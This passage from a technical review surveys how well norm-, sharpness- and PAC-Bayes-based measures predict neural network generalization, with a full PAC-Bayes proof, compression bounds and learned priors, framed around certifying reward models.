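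If three networks have gaps of 10, 14 and 20 points and measures of 3, 7 and 5, the measure orders two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is $(2-1)/3$, or 0.33. A perfect measure scores 1, one that reverses every pair scores $-1$, and a random one scores about 0.

A measure can get a respectable τ just by tracking one hyperparameter. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study, and Jiang and colleagues found that a measure that reflects only depth, and orders networks of equal depth at random, would get a τ of 0.362. To expose such measures, they also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. For the learning rate, there are $3^6 = 729$ groups of three networks, and the average τ over these groups is the measure's score for the learning rate. The average of the scores for all seven hyperparameters is called Ψ. The depth-only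 measure gets a Ψ of only 0.11.

| Measure | High when | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | layers can stretch vectors a long way, relative to the margins | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | training has moved the weights a long way | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | the network is large | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | the weights are large relative to the random noise they can tolerate | 0.293 | 0.360 |
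| Path norm | the routes from input to output carry large weights | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | small changes to the weights can do a lot of damage | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The three measures with negative scores rank networks worse than chance. A developer choosing between two of these networks by the lower spectral bound would have picked the one with the larger gap about 77% of the time. This is partly because the product of spectral norms tends to grow as layers are added, while the gaps in this study shrank. When only depth changed, the spectral bound scored −0.908 and VC dimension −0.909. But the spectral bound also had a negative score for each of the other six hyperparameters. Stronger dropout, for example, usually reduced the gap but seems to have increased the weight norms.

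Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much information each measure gives about the generalization gap once one or two of the hyperparameters are known. The spectral bound did better on this test than the other norm-based measures because the test ignores the direction of the relationship, so a measure that consistently falls as the gap grows still counts as informative. But most of the spectral bound's information came from depth, which a developer can get by counting layers.

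Magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the table, is based on how far a trained network's weights can move in the most harmful direction before its training error reaches 10%. Each weight's change is limited in proportion to its size. The smaller the change the network can tolerate, the sharper it is. The measure scored positively for every hyperparameter, from 0.148 for dropout to 0.824 for depth, and its overall τ corresponds to ordering about 74% of pairs correctly.

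For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the true gaps and ranked the networks by the result. Noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points gave a τ of 0.438 and a Ψ of 0.256; noise of two points gave 0.714 and 0.487. Estimating a network's error from a limited number of fresh examples adds similar noise. If the true error is 25%, the standard error is five points with 75 examples and two points with 470. The best of the 40 measures therefore ranks networks slightly better than a test on 75 labels each if judged by τ, and slightly better than a test on 470 if judged by Ψ. That is impressive for a measure that uses no fresh data, but a developer with a few hundred spare comparisons could do about as well by testing the reward models on them, and would also get a held-out bound.

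### Averages and complete failures

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging. They argue that we should judge a theory of generalization by its worst predictions, even if it is right about most changes to a network. An average can hide these failures. A measure that was always right about six hyperparameters and always wrong about the seventh would have a Ψ of $(6-1)/7$, or 0.71, which is higher than anything in the table.

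They therefore designed their own experiment to find the worst case. They took pairs of settings that differed in only one respect: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with each setting from different random starts, which gives 100 comparisons for each pair of settings. The sign-error is the share of these comparisons in which a measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalization gap, with more weight on larger differences. They discarded pairs of settings where the difference between the gaps was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 changes in width.

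Across 24 measures and more than 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had a sign-error of 100% for at least one change of setting, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In those cases, the measure predicted the wrong direction for every random start.

This is a demanding standard, and several measures had low sign-errors over most of the settings tested. They could still be useful to a developer who knew which changes they handle well. Dziugaite and colleagues broke the results down by type of change:

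- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. As Nagarajan and Kolter had also found, some norm-based bounds grew with more data, here mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Norm-based measures did best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.
- Many measures failed on most changes of depth. One based on PAC-Bayes theory did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10.
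- Every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 100% for changes of width, which had little effect on the gap in the first place.

The two studies disagree about depth. When only depth changed, Jiang and colleagues found a score of 0.934 for the path norm on CIFAR-10. Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on the same dataset, even on average. They point out that most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout while theirs did not, and that the two studies covered different ranges of settings. If these differences explain the disagreement, a measure's record depends heavily on which networks the researchers trained, and a good record on one collection is weak evidence about another. Both studies found that the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures do well on average and that spectral measures do poorly.

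Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain how a measure can work in one setting and fail in another. A support vector machine finds the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of a boundary with a margin of at least 1. Small weights then mean that the two classes are far apart, and there is a valid bound that uses the size of the weights. If someone halves all the weights after training, the classifier makes the same decisions and its error is unchanged, but the formula gives half its previous value. The size of the weights is therefore a reliable sign of good generalization only when training produced the weights in the usual way, and it doesn't cause good generalization even then.

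### Same test error, different measure

In *Position* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang and Louis looked for this kind of failure in deep networks. They changed the training in ways that barely affected test error and checked whether the measures changed.

The path norm did not predict how well the network generalized. To calculate it, one squares every weight, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, and takes the square root of the summed outputs, which adds up the contributions of all the routes through the network. Zhang and Louis also divide by the number of training examples before taking the root. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they increased the number of training examples from 100 to 50,000.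 With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. Test error was much the same in all three cases.

The trend can also reverse when the learning rate changes. Zhang and Louis made the training data harder to learn by replacing a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. As that share grew, the path norm fell when they used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and rose when they used a learning rate of 0.1. Neither experiment alone would support a general conclusion about how the path norm responds to harder data.

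Some of this movement cannot reflect generalization. Many modern networks contain layers that rescale their inputs to a standard size, and some networks are built so that multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the output. Zhang and Louis prove that, in such a network, a steadily growing learning rate with suitable weight decay produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. When they tried growing learning rates on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures increased by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed.

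Zhang and Louis also quantified instability. Among pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, the original PAC-Bayes measure typically differed by a factor of 1.7, the path norm by a factor of 2.9, and the product of spectral norms by a factor of about $10^{28}$. The number of weights didn't differ at all, since the networks in each comparison had the same architecture. As they acknowledge, stability alone doesn't make a measure good, because the number of weights is perfectly stable but predicts generalization poorly.

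The original PAC-Bayes measure has a different weakness. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which are increasingly hard to learn, and the test errors differed accordingly. For a given optimizer and number of examples, though, the measure was almost the same on all three. It did rise from about 3.6 to 4.7 as more of the labels became wrong when they used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, but it stayed between 12 and 13 when they used SGD with the same learning rate. The choice of optimizer affected the measure far more than the number of wrong labels did. If it behaved the same way on reward models, a developer could not use it to tell that one set of human preferences was much harder to learn than another.

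#### A bound that ignores the trained weights

Zhang and Louis got better results from a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It doesn't use the trained weights. Imagine choosing a network's weights at random, with no training, and let $P_S$ be the probability that the resulting network classifies all $n$ training examples correctly. This probability is tiny, but it is less tiny when the labels follow a pattern that the architecture tends to produce anyway. Now pick a function at random from those that fit the training data perfectly, in proportion to how often random weights produce them. For a problem with two classes, its true error $R$ satisfies

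$$-\ln(1-R) < \frac{\ln(1/P_S) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample and at least $1-\gamma$ over the choice of function.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.05, and $P_S$ is $e^{-2000}$. The right-hand side is about 0.20, so the true error is below about 18%. If the labels are coin tosses, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ equally likely ways to label the examples, and the probabilities of producing them add up to 1. A typical labelling therefore has a probability of at most about $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the bound on the error is just over 50%, which is correct for labels that nobody can predict.

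The bound ranked the three image datasets correctly by difficulty. It also tracked the test error when Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network still had a test error of about 3% when they rearranged every image in the same way, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. When they used unrelated random rearrangements for the training and test images, which destroys the pattern, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

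The drawback is that the bound doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Zhang and Louis estimate $P_S$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. Two networks with the same architecture and training data get the same bound, even if one was trained with a good learning rate and the other with a bad one. The bound therefore can't help a developer choose between them. A further difficulty is that reward models usually start training from a pretrained language model, which random weights describe poorly.

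#### Objections to the audit

Zhang and Louis answer three objections, one of which is that the choice of optimizer affects what a network learns, so a good measure should respond to it. They agree, but limit their criticism to changes that leave the test error and predictions essentially the same. Their reply is convincing for the experiment with growing weights, where the function is in theory identical. It is weaker for the path norm on FashionMNIST, since two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes.

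Another objection is that newer measures already correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis say they still found reversals when they tested corrected versions, but their own figures give the objection some support. A version of the PAC-Bayes measure that accounts for each weight's size typically differed by a factor of only 1.09 between networks with nearly equal test errors, compared with 1.7 for the original.

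Critics might also say that the Gaussian process bound is stable only because it leaves out things that matter in practice, such as the features a finite-width network learns during training. Zhang and Louis largely accept this and describe the bound as a tool for calibration. By construction, the bound does not depend on the optimizer, so it deserves no credit for passing that part of the test, but its correct ordering of the datasets is evidence in its favour. In their audit, Zhang and Louis also criticize compression bounds because a tight bound may still fail to explain why a network generalizes.

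### When the test data come from elsewhere

In all these experiments, the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. The developer of a reward model would want a measure that also predicts error on the responses of an optimized policy.

Sharpness seemed a good candidate. The usual argument is that moving to a new dataset slightly shifts the landscape of the loss, and a network in a wide, flat valley will still have a low loss after a small shift. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this idea on larger and more modern networks. They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, which is closely related to the best measure in the 2019 study. For weights $w$ and training loss $L$, it is

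$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

averaged over small batches of training data. This is the most that the loss can rise when each weight changes by no more than a fraction $\rho$ of its size. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next often leaves a network's function unchanged, and it then leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged too.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, which should have made generalization easier to predict. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also studied CLIP, a model of images and text, after further training on ImageNet, and the language model BERT after further training on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, sharpness correlated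 more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. The results fit the theory that flatter networks generalize better even less well on unfamiliar data, where in several cases the sharper networks consistently had lower error.

One could instead ignore the network and measure how different the new data are. In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error on a new source of data by the sum of the error on the old source, a measure of the distance between the two, and a term for how well any single model could do on both. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this theory on many models that they had trained in the ordinary way on three collections of datasets, and found that it did not tightly explain how well the models did on new sources. *ERM++* (2023),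 a paper on the same problem, cites them as finding only a low correlation between a small distance and good performance. Vedantam and colleagues also tried a version of sharpness, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it did not correlate well with performance on new data either.

This should make a developer cautious about assuming a reward model is safe to use as long as the policy stays close to its starting point. Distance might matter more for reward models than it did for these image classifiers, but showing this would require separate evidence.

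None of these studies tested a reward model. The BERT experiment comes closest, because it fine-tuned a language model on human judgements about pairs of texts. But people agree on the answers to most MNLI questions, while they often disagree about which of two responses is better. Noisy preference labels also tend to keep a reward model's training error well above zero, unless it memorizes them. Most of the networks in the two large studies had almost no training error, so a measure that ranked their generalization gaps also ranked their test errors. For reward models, these two rankings could be quite different.

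### From a ranking to a percentage

Even a measure that always ranked reward models correctly would not certify one. Kendall's τ depends only on order, so dividing every value of the measure by a thousand would not change it. The measure could take the same three values for reward models with pairwise errors of 20%, 22% and 24% as for models with errors of 44%, 46% and 48%. The ranking would be perfect in both cases, but the developer would know only which model was best, not whether it was any good. Dziugaite and colleagues chose to compare rankings partly because the bounds behind many of the measures are vacuous, so testing their values would have revealed little. Many of the measures also omit constants or smaller terms from the original theorems, so they are no longer bounds.

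A possible remedy is to learn the scale from networks whose gaps are already known. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) did this using estimates of how far training examples lie from the boundary at which the network would change its answer. They measured these distances at the input and three of the hidden layers, adjusted them for scale, and summarized each layer with five numbers. They then used linear regression to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. They fitted the regression to 90% of a collection of networks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every network had been tested. On average, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in the gap for 216 simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 81% for 216 residual networks on the same dataset, and 96% for 324 residual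 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

These are some of the best results in the field, and they do give a percentage. But the regression needs a few hundred similar networks with known gaps, and finding those gaps means testing each network on fresh labels. For reward models, the same labels would give a held-out bound on the model the developer plans to use. The regression may also be less accurate for other kinds of network. Mouton found that measures based on these distances predict generalization in some settings and not in others. A new version that accounts for the directions in which real data vary did better than other measures on a standard benchmark, but it too was tested only on image classifiers.

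A regression also gives a best guess, which will be too low about as often as it is too high, whereas a certificate needs an upper limit that rarely fails. Adding a safety margin based on past errors would not fully solve the problem. The held-out bound can have 95% confidence because its examples are random draws from the distribution it describes. Researchers choose the networks in a regression rather than drawing them at random from a population that includes the developer's next reward model, so past errors do not establish how often a prediction for that model would be too low.

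## How does a PAC-Bayes bound reach a meaningful number, and on what assumptions?

A developer who divides the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among 100 candidate reward models can give a larger share to a model they expect to do well, which makes its bound tighter. The shares must add up to no more than $\delta$, and the developer must set them before seeing the data. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to every network that training could produce. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard name for guarantees that hold with high probability. David McAllester published some of the first PAC-Bayes theorems in 1998.

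The shares form a probability distribution over models, called the prior, $P$. After training, the developer chooses another distribution, the posterior $Q$, which favours models that fit the data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the developer can choose any $Q$, whether or not it follows from $P$ by Bayes's rule. Each prediction with $Q$ uses a new model drawn from it at random. $R(Q)$ is the average true error of models drawn from $Q$, and $\hat R(Q)$ is their average error on the $m$ training examples. For a reward model, both would be pairwise errors.

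### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ be the KL divergence between a coin with bias $q$ and a coin with bias $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Fix $P$ before drawing the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

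A computer can find the largest $R(Q)$ that this allows. Because $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$, there is also a simpler and looser version:

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Suppose a randomized reward model misorders 20% of its 10,000 training comparisons. If its posterior is 50 nats from the prior, the simpler formula limits its true pairwise error to 25.6% at 95% confidence. At 500 nats, the limit is 36.0%, or 34.5% with the sharper formula.

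The proof has three steps. The difficulty is that $Q$ depends on the sample, so its training error may be misleadingly low. The first step, a change of measure, replaces averages over $Q$ with averages over $P$. For any function $f$ of a model,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

Subtracting the KL divergence from both sides shows why. The left side becomes the average under $Q$ of $\ln\big(e^{f(h)}P(h)/Q(h)\big)$. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $e^{f}P/Q$ under $Q$ is at most the average of $e^{f}$ under $P$. The proof uses the original inequality with $f(h) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h))$, which is large when a model's training error is far from its true error.

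The next step is a moment bound, which limits the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over samples for one fixed model. If the model's true error is $R$, the number of errors $k$ that it makes on $m$ independent examples follows a binomial distribution. Writing out the definition of $\mathrm{kl}$ gives

$$\mathbb E_S\big[e^{f(h)}\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}R^k(1-R)^{m-k}\Big(\frac{k/m}{R}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{1-k/m}{1-R}\Big)^{m-k} = \sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\Big(\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{m-k}.$$

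The unknown error $R$ cancels. Each remaining term is the probability that a coin with bias $k/m$ lands on "error" exactly $k$ times in $m$ tosses, so it is at most 1. There are $m+1$ terms, so the average is at most $m+1$. In 2004, Andreas Maurer lowered this bound to $2\sqrt m$ with a more careful calculation, and *Bound to Disagree* uses his bound.

The last step is Markov's inequality. Let $W$ be the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over models drawn from the prior. Since the prior doesn't depend on the sample, we can average over samples first and models afterwards, so the average of $W$ over samples is also at most $m+1$. By Markov's inequality, $W$ is more than $(m+1)/\delta$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. For all other samples, the change of measure gives

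$$m\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h))\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}.$$

The function $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, so its value at the average errors is at most its average value. Dividing by $m$ completes the proof. $W$ doesn't depend on $Q$, so the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, including one the developer finds by minimizing the bound on the training data.

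### The compression bound

If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single model $h$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$. With a uniform prior over $N$ settings of the weights, the divergence is $\ln N$, the same penalty that made the counting bound useless for large networks. A better prior gives more probability to models with short descriptions.

We can build a prior from a code that represents each model $h$ as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. Let $C(h)$ be the length of the string for $h$. A sequence of fair coin tosses begins with that string with probability $2^{-C(h)}$. No sequence can begin with two of the strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior $P(h)$. The penalty $\ln(1/P(h))$ is then $C(h)\ln 2$.

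For a single model, we can skip the general theorem. Allow model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-C(h)}$ in Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Under the compression bound, with 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a model that takes one kilobyte (8,192 bits) to write down has a penalty of 24 percentage points. To reduce the penalty to five points, the description would have to fit in 356 bits, or about 45 bytes.

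For random labels, which nobody can predict, the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. We could recover the labels from any network that has memorized them, so no code can give such a network a much shorter description, except by extraordinary luck. The penalty for 166,000 bits is 107 points, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. A network that learns a real pattern may have a much shorter description, and so a much smaller penalty.

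### How the numbers came down

Langford and Caruana (2001) computed a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended their method to networks with many more weights than training examples. They divided MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images.

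Their prior was a Gaussian distribution centred on the random weights $w_0$ from which training began, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight. Their posterior was a Gaussian centred on weights $w$, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each. The divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac12\sum_i\Big[\frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda} + \frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda}\Big].$$

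A weight adds nothing to the KL divergence if its posterior matches its prior. It adds more if its mean has moved far from the prior mean, or if its variance must be small because the predictions depend on its exact value. A weight whose variance has to be a hundredth of the prior variance $\lambda$ adds 1.8 nats even if its mean hasn't moved. A million such weights would add 1.8 million nats, far too many for a small bound with 55,000 examples. A small bound is possible only if most weights can vary almost as freely as they did under the prior.

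Dziugaite and Roy started from the trained network and used gradient descent to minimize the bound itself, adjusting the centre and the variances over 200,000 steps. They chose $\lambda$ from a list fixed in advance and spread part of the failure probability over the list to account for the choice. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about a hundredth of a nat per weight. The randomized network had a training error of about 3%, and the bound on its true error was 16.1%. The simpler square-root formula would have given about 24.5%. Bounds for the six networks ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, each with a confidence of 96.5%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. Bounds from 10,000 held-out images were around 3%, so the PAC-Bayes results were a breakthrough for theory but would not have helped anyone who could set aside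 a test set.

Compression made meaningful bounds possible for larger networks and harder datasets. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, began with MobileNet, an image classifier designed to be small. They removed 67% of its parameters, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and reduced its size from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes. Adding a little random noise to the remaining weights barely affected the predictions, so some of the stored detail was unnecessary. Accounting for this lowered the effective size to 350 kilobytes.

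The resulting limit on ImageNet error was 96.5% at 95% confidence. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound was barely non-vacuous. Even this required a sharp version of the theorem, since the square-root formula would have given more than 120%. When Zhou and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses, the limit was 89%. On the ten-class version of MNIST, they compressed a network with 431,000 weights to an effective 6.2 kilobytes and obtained a limit of 46%.

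#### Training in a small subspace

Zhou and colleagues compressed their networks with existing tools. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, designed the training so that the result would have a short description. They write the network's $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A w,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $A$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Training changes only $w$. Anyone with the random seed can recreate $\theta_0$ and $A$ without seeing the data, so the description only has to include $w$.

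Lotfi and colleagues then round each of the $d$ numbers to one of $L$ levels and adjust the levels during training. Common levels get shorter codes than rare ones. If the numbers take $H$ bits each on average, the total length is at most

$$\lceil dH\rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil\log_2 d\rceil) + 2 \text{ bits}.$$

For example, 1,000 numbers quantized to seven levels, at an average of 2 bits each, take 2,184 bits, or 273 bytes, to describe. With 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 12 percentage points. A larger $d$ lets the network fit the data better but lengthens the description. Lotfi and colleagues try several values of $d$ and add a few bits to the description to record their choice.

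Their best description of an MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, and the error bound fell from the earlier 46% to 11.6%. On ImageNet, the bound fell only from 96.5% to 93.5%. These bounds cover the rounded network itself, so they don't require drawing weights at random.

#### Learning the prior

A description can be shorter still if training starts from a better place. The developer may set $\theta_0$ to the weights of a network pretrained on another dataset. It is also permissible to pretrain on part of the available data and compute the bound only from the rest. By Lotfi and colleagues' account, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) used this approach for randomized networks and obtained bounds of 1.5% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR-10. With priors that used no data, their method gave 21.7% and 90.0%, and 90% is what guessing achieves on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues combined learned starting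 points with their own compression method. Their limits, all at 95% confidence, were:

| Dataset | Starting point uses no data | Pretrained on another dataset | Pretrained on part of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

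The middle column is encouraging for reward models, which usually start from a pretrained language model. The knowledge in that model adds nothing to the penalty, as long as its developers trained it without the comparisons used in the bound. Researchers have since applied compression bounds to language models themselves.

### What breaks without each assumption

The moment bound needs independent examples from one distribution, because otherwise the number of errors doesn't follow a binomial distribution. If a dataset of 50,000 examples consists of 5,000 distinct examples copied ten times each, entering $m = 50{,}000$ into the formula gives a penalty about a third as large as it should be. Comparisons that share a prompt or a response are a milder case of the same problem. The theorem also bounds error only on the distribution the sample came from, so it doesn't cover responses from a policy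 that has since changed.

The prior must be fixed before anyone sees the data that enter the bound. The last step of the proof requires this because it averages over samples before averaging over models. Suppose a network has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes, so its training error is zero. If the developer could set the prior equal to the posterior after training, the KL divergence would be zero, and the formula would limit the true error to 0.03% when it is actually 90%.

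This mistake can be less obvious in practice. A developer might train a reward model, notice that its weights lie close to those of some public model, and choose that model as the centre of the prior. The resulting number would not be a valid bound because the comparisons influenced the choice of prior, even though the public model's makers never saw the comparisons. To avoid this, the developer could list the candidate priors in advance and divide the failure probability among them, as Dziugaite and Roy did with $\lambda$. Choosing among 1,000 priors adds only $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 7 nats.

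The error measure also needs a known range. For example, a loss could be zero except on one example in a million, where it is ten million. Its true average would be 10, but a sample of 50,000 examples would have a 95% chance of containing no such example and averaging zero. The loss used to train reward models has no upper limit, so it could behave like this. One remedy is to stop the model from giving any answer a probability too close to zero. *Bound to Disagree* does this for classifiers with ten classes, limiting the loss to about 9.2, but the penalty must then be multiplied by 9.2. Pairwise error already has a range of 1, so it doesn't need this remedy.

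#### Which model the guarantee covers

A bound on $R(Q)$ limits the average error over random draws of the weights. If the average error is at most 16%, no more than half of the draws can have errors above 32%. But the network at the centre of a Gaussian posterior could in principle have any error, because a Gaussian gives zero probability to any single setting of the weights. Dziugaite and Roy found that their original networks did better than the randomized ones, with test errors of 1.3% to 1.8% compared with more than 3%. This comparison comes from test data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

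For a choice between two answers, a simple way to get a guarantee without random predictions is to draw many networks from $Q$ and take a majority vote. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the draws are wrong, so the error of the vote is at most $2R(Q)$. With $R(Q)$ at 16.1%, the limit is twice as high, at 32.2%. A developer would also have to run many reward models to score each pair.

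Compression avoids random draws but can cost accuracy, since a network may make many more errors after pruning and rounding than it did before.

### Is a learned prior just a test set?

The lowest numbers in the table come from networks pretrained on part of the same dataset. Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that these numbers explain little. In their experiments, the best bound often came from leaving the pretrained network almost unchanged. The data in the bound then did little more than test it. In the extreme case, where nothing changes, their bound becomes

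$$R(\theta_0) \le \hat R(\theta_0) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(Dm/\delta)+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the error on the $m$ examples kept out of pretraining. This is a held-out bound with a larger penalty. For a network with ten million weights and 10,000 such examples, it adds 3.9 points, compared with 1.2 for Hoeffding's inequality. Lotfi and colleagues found that a simple held-out bound on the pretrained network matched or beat earlier PAC-Bayes results with learned priors.

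The experiments in *Bound to Disagree* support this criticism. One randomized network for CIFAR-10 had already trained on 60% or 70% of its data before it saw the examples used to compute the bound. Its posterior ended only 1.6 nats from its prior, compared with the 5,144 nats that Dziugaite and Roy needed when they started from random weights. The compressed networks improved little or not at all after pretraining, even when the experimenters searched widely for better settings.

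One reply is that a certificate doesn't have to explain anything. A bound with a learned prior is valid, and the same data can both improve the model and test it. This is worthwhile if the model improves enough. Suppose fine-tuning on 10,000 comparisons moves the posterior 10 nats from the prior. The PAC-Bayes penalty is 3.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a held-out bound on the original model, so fine-tuning has to lower the error by more than 2.1 points to give a better bound. This could happen when the pretrained model is poor or fits the new data badly. With plenty of labels, a developer can usually do better by fine-tuning on some of them and testing on the rest.

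### Does compression explain generalization?

Zhang and Louis object to compression bounds even when the prior uses no data. They computed the two parts of Lotfi and colleagues' bound for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes. The training error of the compressed network was large, and it rose toward the test error as the training set grew. The complexity term, the KL divergence, hardly changed with the number of examples on either dataset. They conclude that the bound mostly measures how well the compression method works. The original network often has almost no training error, so a bound made up mainly of the compressed network's training error does little to explain why the original does well.

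The coding formula partly explains why the complexity term is flat. If $d$ is fixed, the description always contains the same number of rounded numbers, so its length can't vary much with the data. Lotfi and colleagues let the data influence the description by searching for the best $d$ for each dataset. Even if the KL divergence is constant, the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, because the formula divides the divergence by the number of examples. Four times as much data roughly halves the square-root penalty.

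The high training error is harder to answer. The bound still holds as a certificate for the compressed network, since that network does make those errors, but it is an incomplete explanation of the original network. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected the two, and that their bounds favour smaller networks even though larger ones tend to generalize better in practice.

Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues still give good evidence that compressibility is related to generalization. They compared a convolutional network, which uses the arrangement of pixels, with a fully connected network with the same number of weights. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, it lost this advantage and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. When they shuffled the labels, the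 bounds for both networks were 100% at every value of $d$.

They also used the bounds to test whether networks generalize because gradient descent normally uses small random batches. Training on the whole dataset at each step gave nearly the same bounds: 11.2% instead of 11.6% on MNIST, and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for one network on CIFAR-10. Random batches therefore don't seem necessary for networks to be compressible.

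Zhou and colleagues proved that a training method that overfits must, on average, produce networks with long descriptions. An overfitted network does better on its training examples than on new ones, so it contains information about which examples it has seen. They then trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They could remove half of the weights without harming training accuracy, even when every label was random, so pruning by half would have been a poor test for memorization. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

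### Certifying the network as trained

A developer who wants to deploy the original network needs a bound that doesn't require random weights or compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes one that divides the possible inputs into regions. The developer has to choose the regions without using the training set or the trained network. The bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on how many training examples fall into each region.

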